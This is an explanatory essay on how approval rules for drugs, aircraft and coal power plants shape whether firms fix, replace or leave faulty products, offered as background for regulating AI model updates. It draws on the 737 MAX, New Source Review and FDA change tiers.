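# When a new product is easier to approve than an update: incentives for releasing and fixing AI models

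## How approval rules treat new products, updates and products left alone

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product and get a public authority's permission before selling it. Governments use it for products that can do serious harm before buyers notice anything wrong, such as drugs, aircraft and the riskiest medical devices. Some lawmakers and researchers want to extend it to advanced AI models. Each permission covers a particular product, but firms keep correcting faults, adding features and swapping components. Regulators therefore have to decide how much review a change needs, and their decision affects whether firms repair old products, replace them or leave them alone.

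The usual argument for review before sale is that a firm knows more about its product than buyers or officials do. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, retells the standard American example. In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug widely prescribed for strep infections. The company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors began to report deaths. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring firms to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

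The disaster that led the United States to require drug approval came from a changed version of a familiar product. Doctors had good reasons to trust sulfanilamide, but those reasons did not apply to the new solvent, which caused the harm.

Carpenter's preliminary essay *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers whether the drug approval model could suit AI. It describes a two-part process in which the regulator requires the firm to run experiments on a product before marketing it, then uses the results to allow or refuse the sale. Most of the firm's cost comes from the experiments. The process also depends on everyone being able to identify the product, which for a drug is the molecule. Carpenter lists the difficulty of defining the product among the reasons the drug model may fit AI badly.

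An update, meaning any change to a product already on sale, is hard to regulate even when the product is easy to identify. The approval was based on evidence about the old version, so officials must judge how much of that evidence still applies. If they ignore changes, an approval can come to cover a product that nobody reviewed. If they ask for the whole file again each time, a firm must submit as much evidence to replace a bolt as to introduce a new product. Most rules avoid both extremes by using a change trigger, a test for whether an update needs a new review.

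### Three options and three patterns

A firm that finds a fault in a product it already sells can leave the product as it is, make a safety fix, or build a successor. A safety fix is an update that reduces a known risk. A successor is a later version that the firm puts through approval and sells as a new product. Review adds to the cost of both the fix and the successor, usually by different amounts, so it can change which option is cheapest.

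Updating a product is harder than releasing a successor where officials examine a change to an approved product more closely than a new application. The firm then has a reason to put its correction into the next model and leave the old one unchanged. People who own the old model keep the fault until they buy the replacement.

Under some approval rules, updating a product costs more than leaving it alone, because an unchanged product keeps its approval at no further cost while a changed one has to go through review, perhaps as if it were new. The effect is stronger where the law contains a legacy exemption, which spares products already on sale from a new rule, often only while they stay unchanged. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) explains why such exemptions are common. Building a safeguard into a new plant is often cheaper than adding it to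 an old one, and it seems unfair to change the rules halfway through. Self-interest also plays a part, since established firms gain when newcomers face stricter standards, and plants that haven't been built yet have no owners to lobby against those standards.

In Stavins's simple model, an owner runs a machine until the rising cost of maintaining it equals the revenue it brings in. Strict standards for new machines make them more expensive, so fewer enter the market, each machine earns more, and old ones stay profitable for longer. If new machines would be cleaner than old ones even without stricter standards, those standards can raise total pollution for a time. Economists have measured effects of this kind at power plants.

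**Getting an update approved is easier than getting a new product approved.** Officials may ask for evidence only on the changed parts, or may let the rest meet older standards. This gives the firm a reason to keep updating an old design when it might otherwise have started again.

Civil aviation shows this last pattern. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), a manufacturer who changed an approved aircraft before the early 1940s, for example by fitting a different engine, had to apply for a new certificate and meet the standards then in force. This was not a great burden because the standards changed little between applications. When they began to change quickly, the burden grew, and the FAA's predecessor required a new certificate only for very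 extensive changes. For smaller changes, a manufacturer could amend the old certificate and mostly follow the standards of the original approval. Under the 2000 rule, a manufacturer making a major change must meet current standards unless the change is not significant, the part in question is unaffected, or compliance would be impractical or would not materially improve safety.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which was first certified in 1967, and the agency amended the existing certificate although the application listed 201 "significant changes" from the previous model. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's majority staff, cites an analyst's estimate that putting new engines on the old design would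 cost about $3 billion, against some $10 billion for a new aircraft. Much of that gap must be engineering, and Boeing was also in a hurry because American Airlines was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, so the choice of a derivative is weak evidence of the approval rule's influence. There is much stronger evidence that the rule shaped the design. Standards at the time called for a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and extra pilot training for airlines, and laid out a plan to argue that compliance was impractical. The FAA accepted the argument. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. New flight-control software called MCAS played a critical part in both crashes, and some experts think the missing alerting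 system might have lessened the pilots' confusion.

An amendment can still require a long and difficult review, however. In August 2026, the FAA approved a smaller version, the 737 MAX-7, again by amended certificate, but the process was much more demanding than before (FAA, 2026). The review took almost a decade, and the agency required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerting and the engine anti-ice system.

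### A worked example

An invented example shows how review costs enter a firm's choice. Suppose engineering costs 2 for a safety fix and 6 for a successor, and review costs 3 for either. Leaving the fault in place costs the firm 8 in lost sales and complaints, and costs the public another 20 in injuries that the firm does not pay for. With review included, the fix costs the firm 5, the successor 9 and inaction 8, so the firm fixes the fault.

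If the review of a fix costs 10 and nothing else changes, the fix costs 12 in total. The firm leaves the fault alone because that costs it only 8, although the loss to everyone together, including the firm, is 28. If leaving the fault costs the firm 10 instead of 8, releasing the successor becomes its cheapest option.

| Situation | Fix | Successor | Leave | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
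| Review costs 3 for either | 5 | 9 | 8 | Fix |
| Review of a fix rises to 10 | 12 | 9 | 8 | Leave |
| The same, and leaving costs the firm 10 | 12 | 9 | 10 | Successor |

The example has a consequence that is easy to miss. A fix needs less engineering than a successor, so if both face the same review, the fix is always the cheaper of the two. A rule that treats every changed product exactly like a new one therefore gives a firm no reason to prefer a successor. It gives the firm a reason to do nothing. With these numbers the successor beats the fix only when reviewing the fix costs at least 4 more than reviewing the successor, and even then it must also beat inaction. That is a demanding condition, and it is worth keeping in mind whenever someone claims that a rule makes new products easier to approve than updates. (The condition is looser if the firm was going to build the successor anyway,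 since correcting the fault in it may then cost next to nothing.)

Penalties for inaction do not by themselves give a firm reason to fix a fault rather than release a successor. Regulators can demand new warnings or pull a product from the market, and the threat of either raises the cost of leaving a fault. But if a fix costs the firm 12 and a successor costs 9, a heavier penalty only leads it to release the successor. To get the fix, the regulator has to bring the fix's review cost below 7, or below 6 if leaving the fault still costs the firm only 8.

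### Why firms save up fixes

The example has a single fault, but most firms find faults continually. If a review costs about the same however many fixes it covers, firms have a reason to hold fixes back until several are ready.

Let F be the cost of one submission, a the number of faults that turn up each month, and w the cost to the firm of leaving one fault uncorrected for a month. If the firm submits every T months, it pays F/T a month for review. Over one interval aT faults accumulate and each waits T/2 months on average, which comes to awT/2 per month. The total monthly cost is

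F/T + awT/2

A longer interval lowers the review cost and raises the waiting cost. The total is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2F/(aw))

Shops use the same arithmetic to decide how often to reorder stock. If the review cost F is 3, one fault appears each month, and the waiting cost is 1.5, the best interval is √(6/1.5), or two months. If F rises to 12, the best interval doubles to four months, because it grows with the square root of F. The average fault then stays in the product for two months instead of one.

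This calculation counts only the firm's own cost of waiting. If the public bears 20 for every 8 that the firm bears, as in the earlier example, the full cost of waiting is 3.5 times the firm's. Even at the lower review cost, the best interval for everyone is then a little over one month, and the firm waits nearly twice that long.

Under the formula, a charge for each fix, unlike a charge for each submission, does not affect the interval, because the firm eventually pays it whatever the timetable. The formula also assumes faults of ordinary severity. A firm with a dangerous fault has a strong reason to file at once, and it will probably include the minor fixes it has been saving in the same submission.

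### The case for reviewing updates

Regulators should still scrutinize updates, because even a well-meant change can introduce a new fault. Boeing's engineers, for example, designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later modified it to stop the nose pitching up at low speed. In a letter introducing the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the chairman of the panel of US and foreign aviation officials described MCAS's evolution from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication had kept people from thinking through the consequences. Boeing made that change before any MAX was on sale, but updates carry a similar risk, because evidence about how software behaves in one setting is poor evidence about how it behaves in another.

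How much review this justifies depends on how often fixes go wrong and how badly. In the example with invented numbers, a working fix saves the public 20. Suppose a botched fix leaves the old fault in place and adds a new one that costs the public 100. A review so heavy that the firm gives up on the fix is then better for the public than no review only if more than one fix in six is botched. A review that costs 3, catches the botched fixes and leaves the firm willing to make the good ones is better than either. So the debate in most industries should be about the price and speed of review, and about which updates need it.

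The other argument is that small changes add up. The FAA argued in 2000 that each model in a series may differ little from the one before, yet the last may differ considerably from the first. Suppose a change trigger applies to any difference of 10 units or more, and a firm makes a series of updates of 4 units each. If officials compare each version with the one just before it, the trigger never applies. If they compare each version with the one they originally approved, it applies at the third update. Medical AI software raises the same problem when its makers retrain it repeatedly.

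The panel on the 737 MAX found much the same weakness in practice. The FAA had followed its rule for changed products, which worked for discrete changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, interactions between systems or pilots' responses. Applicants had to show that the changed and affected parts complied, but nobody had to analyse all the interactions across the whole aircraft.

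People who know the industry disagree about whether a new certificate would have helped. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that experts interviewed for a separate government review consistently said it would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", and the committee's staff thought a new certification might have exposed the danger. The engineer's case is stronger for the alerting system, because the exception Boeing relied on exists only for changed products. The answer is less clear for MCAS, because the software was new and needed review under either procedure, and the reviewers might have missed the same things.

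In December 2020, Congress passed a law ordering the FAA to revise its policy on amended certificates, which led to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). One idea was to stop manufacturers amending a certificate once a design reaches a certain age. Aviation Daily's *FAA's Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds* reports that a study by the research organisation Mitre found "no clear safety benefit" in such a limit, and more promise in applying the newer rules to the areas that matter most for safety. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), an advisory body with many manufacturers among its members, addressed the problem of accumulated changes. It proposed that the FAA decide whether a manufacturer needs a new certificate by comparing the resulting aircraft with a reference design. The present rule is based on the extent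 of the proposed change. The committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) also proposed a clearer definition of a "significant" change, under which officials would count all previous relevant changes to the baseline product.

Counting past changes closes the loophole but can discourage safety fixes. A firm whose product has already moved 8 units from the approved version can make only a very small update before triggering a review. If the next update it needs is a safety fix of 4 units, the firm must also pay for a review of all the earlier changes, so leaving the fault alone is again the cheapest option.

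Owners and modifiers of small aircraft made a similar complaint about the 2000 rule. The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents many of them, told the FAA that more expensive approval would "block safety improvements", since few people would try to improve older aircraft. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority made the opposite complaint, that the rule would let manufacturers use outdated standards indefinitely in any part of an aircraft they did not change. The FAA did not agree that the rule would discourage improvements, but it still adopted a simpler procedure for most aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less. It defended leaving unchanged parts alone on the grounds that requiring them to meet new standards could make an aircraft less safe, because redesign brings unforeseen problems.

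## Power plants: the best-measured case

The best measurements of how firms respond to a legacy exemption come from coal-fired power plants in the United States. Under New Source Review, which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977, anyone building a large new source of air pollution must first get a permit, which requires installing the best available pollution controls. Congress exempted existing plants, but a plant loses the exemption if its owner makes a "major modification", and it must then go through the same review as a new one. Modifying a plant corresponds to updating an AI model, and building a replacement plant corresponds to releasing a successor.

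The exemption saved owners of existing boilers a great deal of money and time. Under the 1970 version of the act, the owner of a new boiler could often comply by burning low-sulphur coal. The 1977 amendments required new boilers to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise release, which in practice meant installing a scrubber, a unit that strips the gas from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) quotes official estimates of $25 million to $150 million to fit a scrubber to a 100-megawatt boiler, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run it. Permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014.

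Lawmakers thought the exemption would soon stop mattering. They expected a coal plant to last about 30 years, and one senator told a hearing that most of the plants then over 20 years old would close within the next 5 to 20 years. Yet more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. By 2012, more than three-quarters of the country's coal capacity was over 30 years old (The Regulatory Review, *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, 2016). These figures suggest that the exemption kept old plants running, but they don't rule out that coal plants simply last longer than anyone expected.

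### Where maintenance ends

Every plant needs repairs, so the rule exempts routine maintenance from the change trigger. Owners, environmental groups and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have argued ever since about which projects count as routine maintenance.

By the late 1980s, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had decayed so far that they were often or always out of service. The company would normally have scrapped them, but according to court documents cited by Bialek and colleagues, it replaced or redesigned boiler parts between 1988 and 2000. This work cost several times as much as the whole generating unit had originally, though inflation presumably explains some of the difference. If work on that scale counts as maintenance, an owner can keep an exempt plant running indefinitely.

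The other case is Detroit Edison, which in 2000 proposed to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) reports that the new blades would have made the units more reliable and reduced the fuel burned per kilowatt-hour. An EPA regional administrator ruled that the replacement was a major modification. To comply, the company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output to its earlier level.

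An upgrade that saved fuel could trigger a pollution review. As Stavins explains, officials compared a plant's actual emissions before the change with its projected emissions afterwards, and a more efficient plant is cheaper to run, so its owner runs it more. Suppose new blades cut emissions per unit of electricity by 5% and the plant then generates 10% more. Its total emissions rise by 4.5%, even if the extra electricity replaces output from a dirtier plant.

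For most of the programme's first two decades, the EPA enforced the trigger lightly. It did rule in 1988 that a Wisconsin utility's plan to overhaul several coal units needed review, and a court agreed in 1990. In 1998 the agency began asking utilities about past work, and in November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over projects going back 15 to 20 years. The government wanted the owners to install modern controls or shut the plants, and to pay up to $27,500 for each day of violation. Utilities replied that the EPA had redefined maintenance after the fact, and an industry council called the policy "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units". In 2003, under a new administration, the EPA issued a rule that would have treated replacement work as routine if it cost less in a year than 20% of the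 plant's capital cost. A federal appeals court blocked the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006.

The dispute continues. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's rules for deciding when a modification triggers review, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process* reports. Separate greenhouse-gas standards from 2024 had a similar trigger, requiring carbon capture at coal plants whose owners made a large modification. EPA (2026) announced their repeal in September.

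### How a stricter rule can raise pollution

Strict standards can keep old equipment in use longer. Whether this increases pollution depends on how much replacement slows and how much cleaner new equipment would have been without the standards.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose 100 old plants each emit 10 units of pollution a year, and owners replace ten of them every year with plants that emit 6. Annual pollution falls by 40 units each year until the last old plant is gone, then stays at 600. Now suppose a rule cuts a new plant's emissions to 1 but makes it so expensive that owners replace only four plants a year. Annual pollution then falls by 36 units each year, so for the first eleven years it is higher than it would have been without the rule. After that it is lower, and it keeps falling until it reaches 100 in year 25. If owners replaced plants at a third of these speeds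 in both cases, pollution would be higher under the rule for more than thirty years. If new plants without the rule were no cleaner than old ones, pollution would never be higher under the rule.

The economist Howard Gruenspecht worked out this result for cars in 1982. In his model, which Stavins surveys, an owner scraps a car when repairing it would cost more than the difference between its repaired value and its scrap value. Tighter emission standards raise the price of new cars, which pushes some buyers towards used ones. This makes used cars more valuable, so more of them are worth repairing. Gruenspecht estimated how strongly buyers and owners respond to prices, then applied those estimates to the 1981 US standards. He calculated that the standards would cut new-car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1% higher than without the standards for the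 first four years, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions would fall from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions would be 4.5% lower than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions 15% lower.

These are projections based on estimated responses, and they show a small, brief perverse effect. Stavins expects the problem to be worst for equipment that wears out and goes out of date slowly, such as power plants and buildings. Earlier research on electricity partly supports him. One study of 1969 to 1983 found that regulation had raised the average age of plants by more than 22%, but it mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions.

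### Did exempt plants last longer?

Bialek, Gregory and their colleagues began the most thorough test in the 2022 draft. They assembled records on 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017, during which 542 boilers retired, and compared exempt boilers with those subject to New Source Review. The comparison allowed for age, size, the sulphur in nearby coal, local electricity markets and the many state limits on sulphur dioxide, which nobody had compiled before.

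In the published version, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) estimate that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. That implies a retirement rate of about 4% a year without the exemption and 1.6% with it. If those rates held steady, about 66 of every 100 boilers would still be running after ten years without the exemption, and 85 with it. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year. One would expect this if scrubbers make new plants more expensive to run as well as to build, since a utility with both kinds will first use the one that is cheaper to run.

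The finding depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. In the raw data, exempt boilers were used less and retired more often, because they were older and smaller. Bialek and colleagues argue that any remaining bias probably makes the effect look smaller than it is, since newer boilers are more efficient and should last longer and run more. That is plausible, but the effects were smaller, though in the same direction, when they limited the sample to boilers built around the cutoff, where the two groups are most alike. The effect on operating hours also disappeared after about 2010, when gas became cheap and regulators introduced new environmental rules.

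The estimate of the harm is much less certain. The published study puts the damage from extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, but the draft put it at $65 billion for 1998 alone. The estimates for retirement and running hours changed far less between versions, and both grew.

Some evidence points the other way. Bushnell and Wolfram found that generating units in counties that failed the national ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar units elsewhere, although a replacement in those counties would have faced stricter rules. The pattern was weaker in states where many other counties also failed the standard, which would have made a replacement expensive almost anywhere nearby. They took this as a sign that the exemption kept some plants open, though they called their evidence on retirements "intriguing, but not conclusive".

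### Did owners stop updating them?

The exemption keeps old plants running longer. The change trigger could also discourage owners from improving the plants they keep, and two studies test for this directly.

List, Millimet and McHone (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, examined more than 2,500 decisions about modifying plants and 2,200 about closing them in New York State between 1980 and 1990. New Source Review costs more in counties that fail national air standards, so they expected owners there to be the most reluctant to trigger it. They matched plants in those counties with similar plants elsewhere. Owners in the stricter counties modified their plants less often, but the rule did little to hasten the closure of dirty plants. The study is good evidence that owners avoided triggering the review, but weaker evidence that the public lost useful improvements,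 because some of the missing projects may have been expansions that would have increased pollution, the kind of project the rule is meant to catch.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, used the burst of enforcement in the late 1990s to test whether fear of triggering review holds back investment. Owners of plants with scrubbers had little to fear because they had already paid for the most expensive control, while owners of exempt plants without scrubbers had a lot to lose. When enforcement tightened, capital investment fell at the exempt plants without scrubbers. The 2006 draft, which covered 329 plants, put the fall at 6.1% relative to the scrubbed plants between 1998 and 2002. Investment at the plants without scrubbers then sped up and had caught up by 2004, after the government had signalled that it would relax enforcement, so owners seem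 to have postponed investment rather than abandoned it.

The 6.1% estimate is somewhat uncertain. Plants with scrubbers were larger and newer than those without, and investment in the two groups followed different trends before 1998. The trends matched only after the researchers dropped the plants that had entered a sulphur trading scheme early, and the fall was statistically significant only when they also corrected for the effect of breakdowns on output. Other versions of the calculation gave smaller or uncertain effects.

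The published study found no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions. The draft's estimates, based on hourly records from nearly 900 generating units, rule out even a 1% loss of fuel efficiency at the vulnerable plants. So the industry was right that strict enforcement discouraged investment, but the loss of efficiency it warned about did not occur in those years. The owners may have put off work that mattered little, or the slowdown in investment may have been too short for any damage to show.

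Enforcement also had benefits. Bialek and colleagues cite research showing that plants cut their emissions when they became likely to be sued, and that investigations between 1999 and 2015 led to settlements that ended the exemption for 275 boilers. A looser trigger for review would have let Detroit Edison replace its turbine blades without one, but it would also have made it easier for companies to rebuild worn-out plants as Duke did.

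### Applying the evidence to other products

New Source Review can show only one of the three patterns, in which the cheapest course is to change nothing. New plants and heavily modified ones both faced the strictest standards, so an owner could not escape review by building a replacement. There is strong evidence that owners responded by keeping old plants and running them for more hours, fairly good evidence that they delayed investment, and no evidence that they changed maintenance spending or fuel efficiency. This evidence does not show whether firms rush out new products when updates are harder to approve.

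A coal plant lasts for decades, so an exemption written in 1977 could still affect decisions in the 2000s. Software developers may replace a version within months, but an exemption for old software would matter for as long as customers kept using it. That could be a short time for a chatbot and a long time for a program built into hospital equipment.

The size of the utilities' response is even harder to apply to software. An owner who triggered New Source Review had to buy a scrubber, which cost far more than the paperwork. A software firm that triggers a review may only have to repeat its tests. The owner of a dirty plant also loses few customers by leaving it dirty, because most of the people who breathe the smoke don't decide where to buy power. A software firm's customers often notice faults and complain, which gives the firm a reason to fix them that the utilities never had.

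## Drugs: changing an approved medicine

A drug firm that changes an approved medicine rarely has to buy anything as expensive as a scrubber. The burden is mainly studies and waiting, so drugs are a closer comparison for products reviewed through tests and paperwork. American law sorts changes to drugs by risk, so a firm can make some immediately but needs permission for others.

### How the FDA sorts updates

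A firm that wants to sell a new drug in the United States files a new drug application (NDA), which describes the drug's composition, labelling and manufacture and gives evidence that it is safe and works. After approval, the firm must tell the FDA about every change to the conditions in that application. FDA (2004) adopted the present system of tiers for these changes after publishing a proposal in 1999. Under the current rule, eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, the tier for a manufacturing change depends on how likely the change is to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

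| Tier | When the firm may sell the changed drug | Example | FDA's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the FDA approves the change | A different inactive ingredient | 4 months |
| 30-day notice | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects | Equipment of a new design for a protein drug, with the same process | 6 months |
| Immediate notice | As soon as the FDA receives the notice | An extra quality test | 6 months |
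| Annual report | At once | Less of an ingredient that affects only colour | None |

The targets come from the FDA's fee agreement with the industry. A firm can ask for a faster decision if delay would endanger public health or cause the firm extraordinary hardship. In the two middle tiers, the FDA can later reject the change and order the firm to stop selling the altered drug.

These tiers let firms make many safety fixes without waiting for approval. A firm that learns of a new side effect can strengthen its warning and ship the new label as soon as the FDA receives the notice, although it must wait for approval before changing the summary at the top of the label. For most physical changes, though, the tier depends on what could go wrong, regardless of what the firm hopes to improve. A new inactive ingredient has to wait for approval even if it keeps the drug stable for longer.

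### What a new version costs and earns

A firm can also seek approval for a new version of an existing drug, usually through section 505(b)(2) of the drug law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) describes this route as covering a new use of a listed drug or another change to it. The applicant can rely partly on studies it did not run, including those behind the FDA's approval of the earlier drug. It must also supply the evidence needed to support the change, which may be one comparison of blood levels in a few dozen volunteers or a full clinical trial.

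A new version takes longer to review than a manufacturing update and costs the firm more. The FDA usually aims to review a new version within ten months. It charges more than $4 million for an application with clinical data and about half that for one without, but nothing for a supplement to an approved application. Some firms have to file a new application. For example, the holder of a 505(b)(2) approval cannot use a supplement to switch to another active ingredient or dosage form.

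The new version can earn more, however. If the firm had to run new clinical trials for approval, the FDA will not approve a generic copy of the change for three years. An active ingredient that the FDA has never approved gets five years of protection. A firm can also claim the three years on a supplement, because they depend on the trials and not on the type of application. A cleaner factory or a more reliable process normally needs no such trials and gets no exclusivity.

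The review rules therefore do not favour successors over updates. Exclusivity favours improvements that need clinical trials, such as a new use or a once-a-day tablet, over improvements in how a firm makes the drug. Exclusivity for the new version does not stop generic firms from copying the old one, so the firm gains only if it can persuade doctors to prescribe the new version.

### Why old factories stay in use

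Price (2014) argues in *Making Do in Making Drugs* that this combination keeps drug companies relying on outdated plants and processes, despite recalls, contamination and shortages. FDA warning letters have described rusty tools in sterile areas, leaking ceilings and mould. In the summary by the legal blog Written Description (2013), the main regulatory barrier is that a firm must describe its manufacturing methods in its application. Approval then covers the process as well as the drug, so a firm that finds a better process has to show that the drug is still the same.

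Price also blames weak patent incentives. A rival's process is hard to inspect, so a patent on a manufacturing method is hard to enforce. Review costs and weak patents both discourage firms from modernising. Unlike the boiler studies, Price does not compare firms that faced review with similar firms that did not, so the explanation is good but the effect is unmeasured. Firms do change processes when enough money is at stake. In 2016 Janssen won approval to switch its patented HIV drug Prezista from batch to continuous production, in which ingredients flow through linked machines without stopping.

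The American review may be the smaller part of the burden. A firm that sells worldwide needs permission from many regulators for the same change, and industry estimates commonly put the time to get them all at three to five years. Those estimates come from firms that want lighter rules, but the problem is real. Suppose a firm sells a drug in 60 countries, most of which approve a change within a year while the slowest takes four. Even if the American regulator decided faster, the firm would still have to make both the old and new versions until the last country approved the change, keep their stocks apart and send each country the right one.

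Review can prolong a drug shortage, but there is little evidence that it causes many. An FDA-led task force reported in 2019 that 62% of the drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 did so after manufacturing or quality problems. It mostly blamed low profits and buyers who do not pay more for reliable production. Regulation mattered later, because a firm that wants to restore supply by adding a factory or a new source of ingredients may need approval in several countries.

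### Approving future updates in advance

A change control plan that a regulator approves in advance can shorten the wait. The US rule has long allowed a firm to submit a protocol that names a type of manufacturing change, the tests it will run and the results that would count as a pass. If the FDA approves the protocol, it may let the firm make the change under a lighter tier.

The international guideline ICH Q12 extends the idea. Regulators and drug companies wrote it together through the International Council for Harmonisation and adopted it in 2019. It lets a firm and a regulator agree which parts of the application are "established conditions", meaning that the firm must report changes to them, and which tier applies to each. The firm can change everything else under its own quality system. The guideline also describes a two-step protocol much like the American one. (The FDA now accepts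 similar plans for medical AI software.)

Under the American review targets, the time a protocol saves depends on how often the firm uses it. Suppose the FDA takes four months to approve a protocol for adding factories, and each new factory then needs only a 30-day notice. Adding one factory requires five months of review, compared with four without the protocol, though the firm can build the factory while the FDA reviews the protocol. Adding three factories requires seven months instead of twelve.

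There is little evidence of uptake. The FDA opened a pilot for up to nine applications in 2019 and issued its final version of the guideline in 2021. The EU adopted the guideline but warned that some of its tools did not fit existing EU law. Partial adoption matters because a firm that can make a change quickly in the United States must still make the old version for every country that has not agreed to the plan.

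### Warnings that firms cannot change

Two parts of American drug law discourage or prevent firms from updating safety information, and neither does so through the length of a review.

When Congress began to require evidence of safety in 1938, it exempted drugs already on sale if their labels kept the same statements about conditions of use. In 1962 it added a requirement for evidence that drugs work, and again exempted some older products on similar terms. The FDA reads both legacy exemptions narrowly. A firm loses its exemption if it changes the formula, the dose or the recommended use, and a firm that claims one must prove that nothing has changed. On a strict reading, even adding new safety instructions could end the exemption.

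This resembles the exemption for old power plants, but it probably affects few products today. The FDA thinks that hardly any drugs still qualify, and it has mostly tolerated old unapproved drugs until it had a reason to act. For example, many firms sold colchicine, an ancient gout remedy, without an approved application. One of them, URL Pharma, then ran a trial, which found that a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high dose, with fewer side effects. The FDA approved the company's version in 2009 and granted it exclusivity, and the price rose from about nine cents a tablet to nearly five dollars. Exclusivity gave firms a reason to run that trial, which the exemption had not, but it was expensive for patients and insurers.

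The newer freeze applies to generic drugs, which fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. Two women who had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for years developed a severe movement disorder and sued the makers for failing to warn them adequately. Federal law requires a generic's label to match the brand-name label, and the FDA told the Supreme Court that generic makers could not use the immediate-notice tier to add a warning. They could only ask the FDA to change the labels for everyone. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held by five votes to four that the women could not sue for failure to warn, because the makers could not obey both the federal rule and a state duty to warn. Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it had allowed a patient's claim against a brand-name maker because that firm could have strengthened its label without waiting for FDA approval.

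A generic maker therefore cannot add a warning on its own and has little legal reason to press for one. If the brand-name firm has left the market, no company selling the drug can add a warning on its own. The FDA can order a new warning, and in 2013 it proposed letting generic makers add warnings as brand-name firms do. Generic firms objected that the change would expose them to lawsuits, and the FDA withdrew the proposal in 2018.

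### Levothyrox: a fix that went wrong

The 2017 change to Levothyrox in France complicates the case for lighter review. Levothyrox contains a thyroid hormone, and small differences in dose matter. The French regulator asked its maker, Merck, to change the formula as a safety fix because the amount of hormone could vary between batches and fall over time, according to ANSM's *Les médicaments à base de lévothyroxine disponibles en France* (2021). Merck kept the hormone and replaced one inactive ingredient, lactose, with mannitol and citric acid.

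Merck compared the old and new versions of Levothyrox in 204 healthy volunteers. The new version passed the European test, which requires the average amount of hormone absorbed to stay within about 10% of the old product's. It replaced the old version in March 2017, and patients could not get another brand of tablet until October. In *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*, Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019) count 31,411 patients who reported harm in the 13 months after the change, or 1.43% of those who switched. The regulator, ANSM, found the same kinds of complaint as with the old version but at a "totally unexpected" frequency, which it could not explain.

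Concordet and colleagues argue that the approval test measured the wrong thing, because average absorption can stay the same while some people absorb much more and others much less. When they reanalysed the trial, only 33% of volunteers were individually within the permitted range. But Merck gave each volunteer each version once, so the figure also includes ordinary variation from one occasion to the next. If a person's measured absorption typically varies by about 18%, roughly two-thirds of volunteers would fall outside the range even if the two tablets were identical. The reanalysis therefore shows that the trial could not rule out a problem for individuals, but not that there was one. In *Authors' Reply to Coste et al* (2019), Concordet, Gandia and colleagues said that they had not tried to explain the patients' symptoms.

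The largest study found no sign of serious harm. Dray-Spira, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Conséquences du passage à la nouvelle formule du Lévothyrox en France*, compared about a million patients who took the new version in 2017 with a million similar patients who took the old one in 2016. Deaths and hospital stays did not rise. Thyroid tests rose by 31%, partly because officials had advised extra monitoring for some patients. By the end of the year, 18% of patients had moved to another brand. Doctors' consultations rose by 2%, and the increase came between August and October regardless of when a patient had switched, which fits the burst of publicity better than a poisonous ingredient. However, insurance records don't reliably capture symptoms such as tiredness or hair loss, so the study cannot show that patients imagined their symptoms.

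Similar cases elsewhere are consistent with both explanations. In New Zealand, reports of side effects from a thyroid drug rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months after its maker changed the inactive ingredients and the tablet's look and taste. *The Nocebo Effect* attributes the surge largely to patients' expectations of harm. In the Netherlands, a shortage forced patients to change brands at the same dose. According to *Hypothyroidism*, between 24% and 63% of them then showed signs of too much hormone, while about 20% of patients who stayed on the old brand had abnormal levels of any kind. Another study of brand changes found no effect. Some French patients probably needed a new dose, and a blood test a few weeks after the switch would have identified them.

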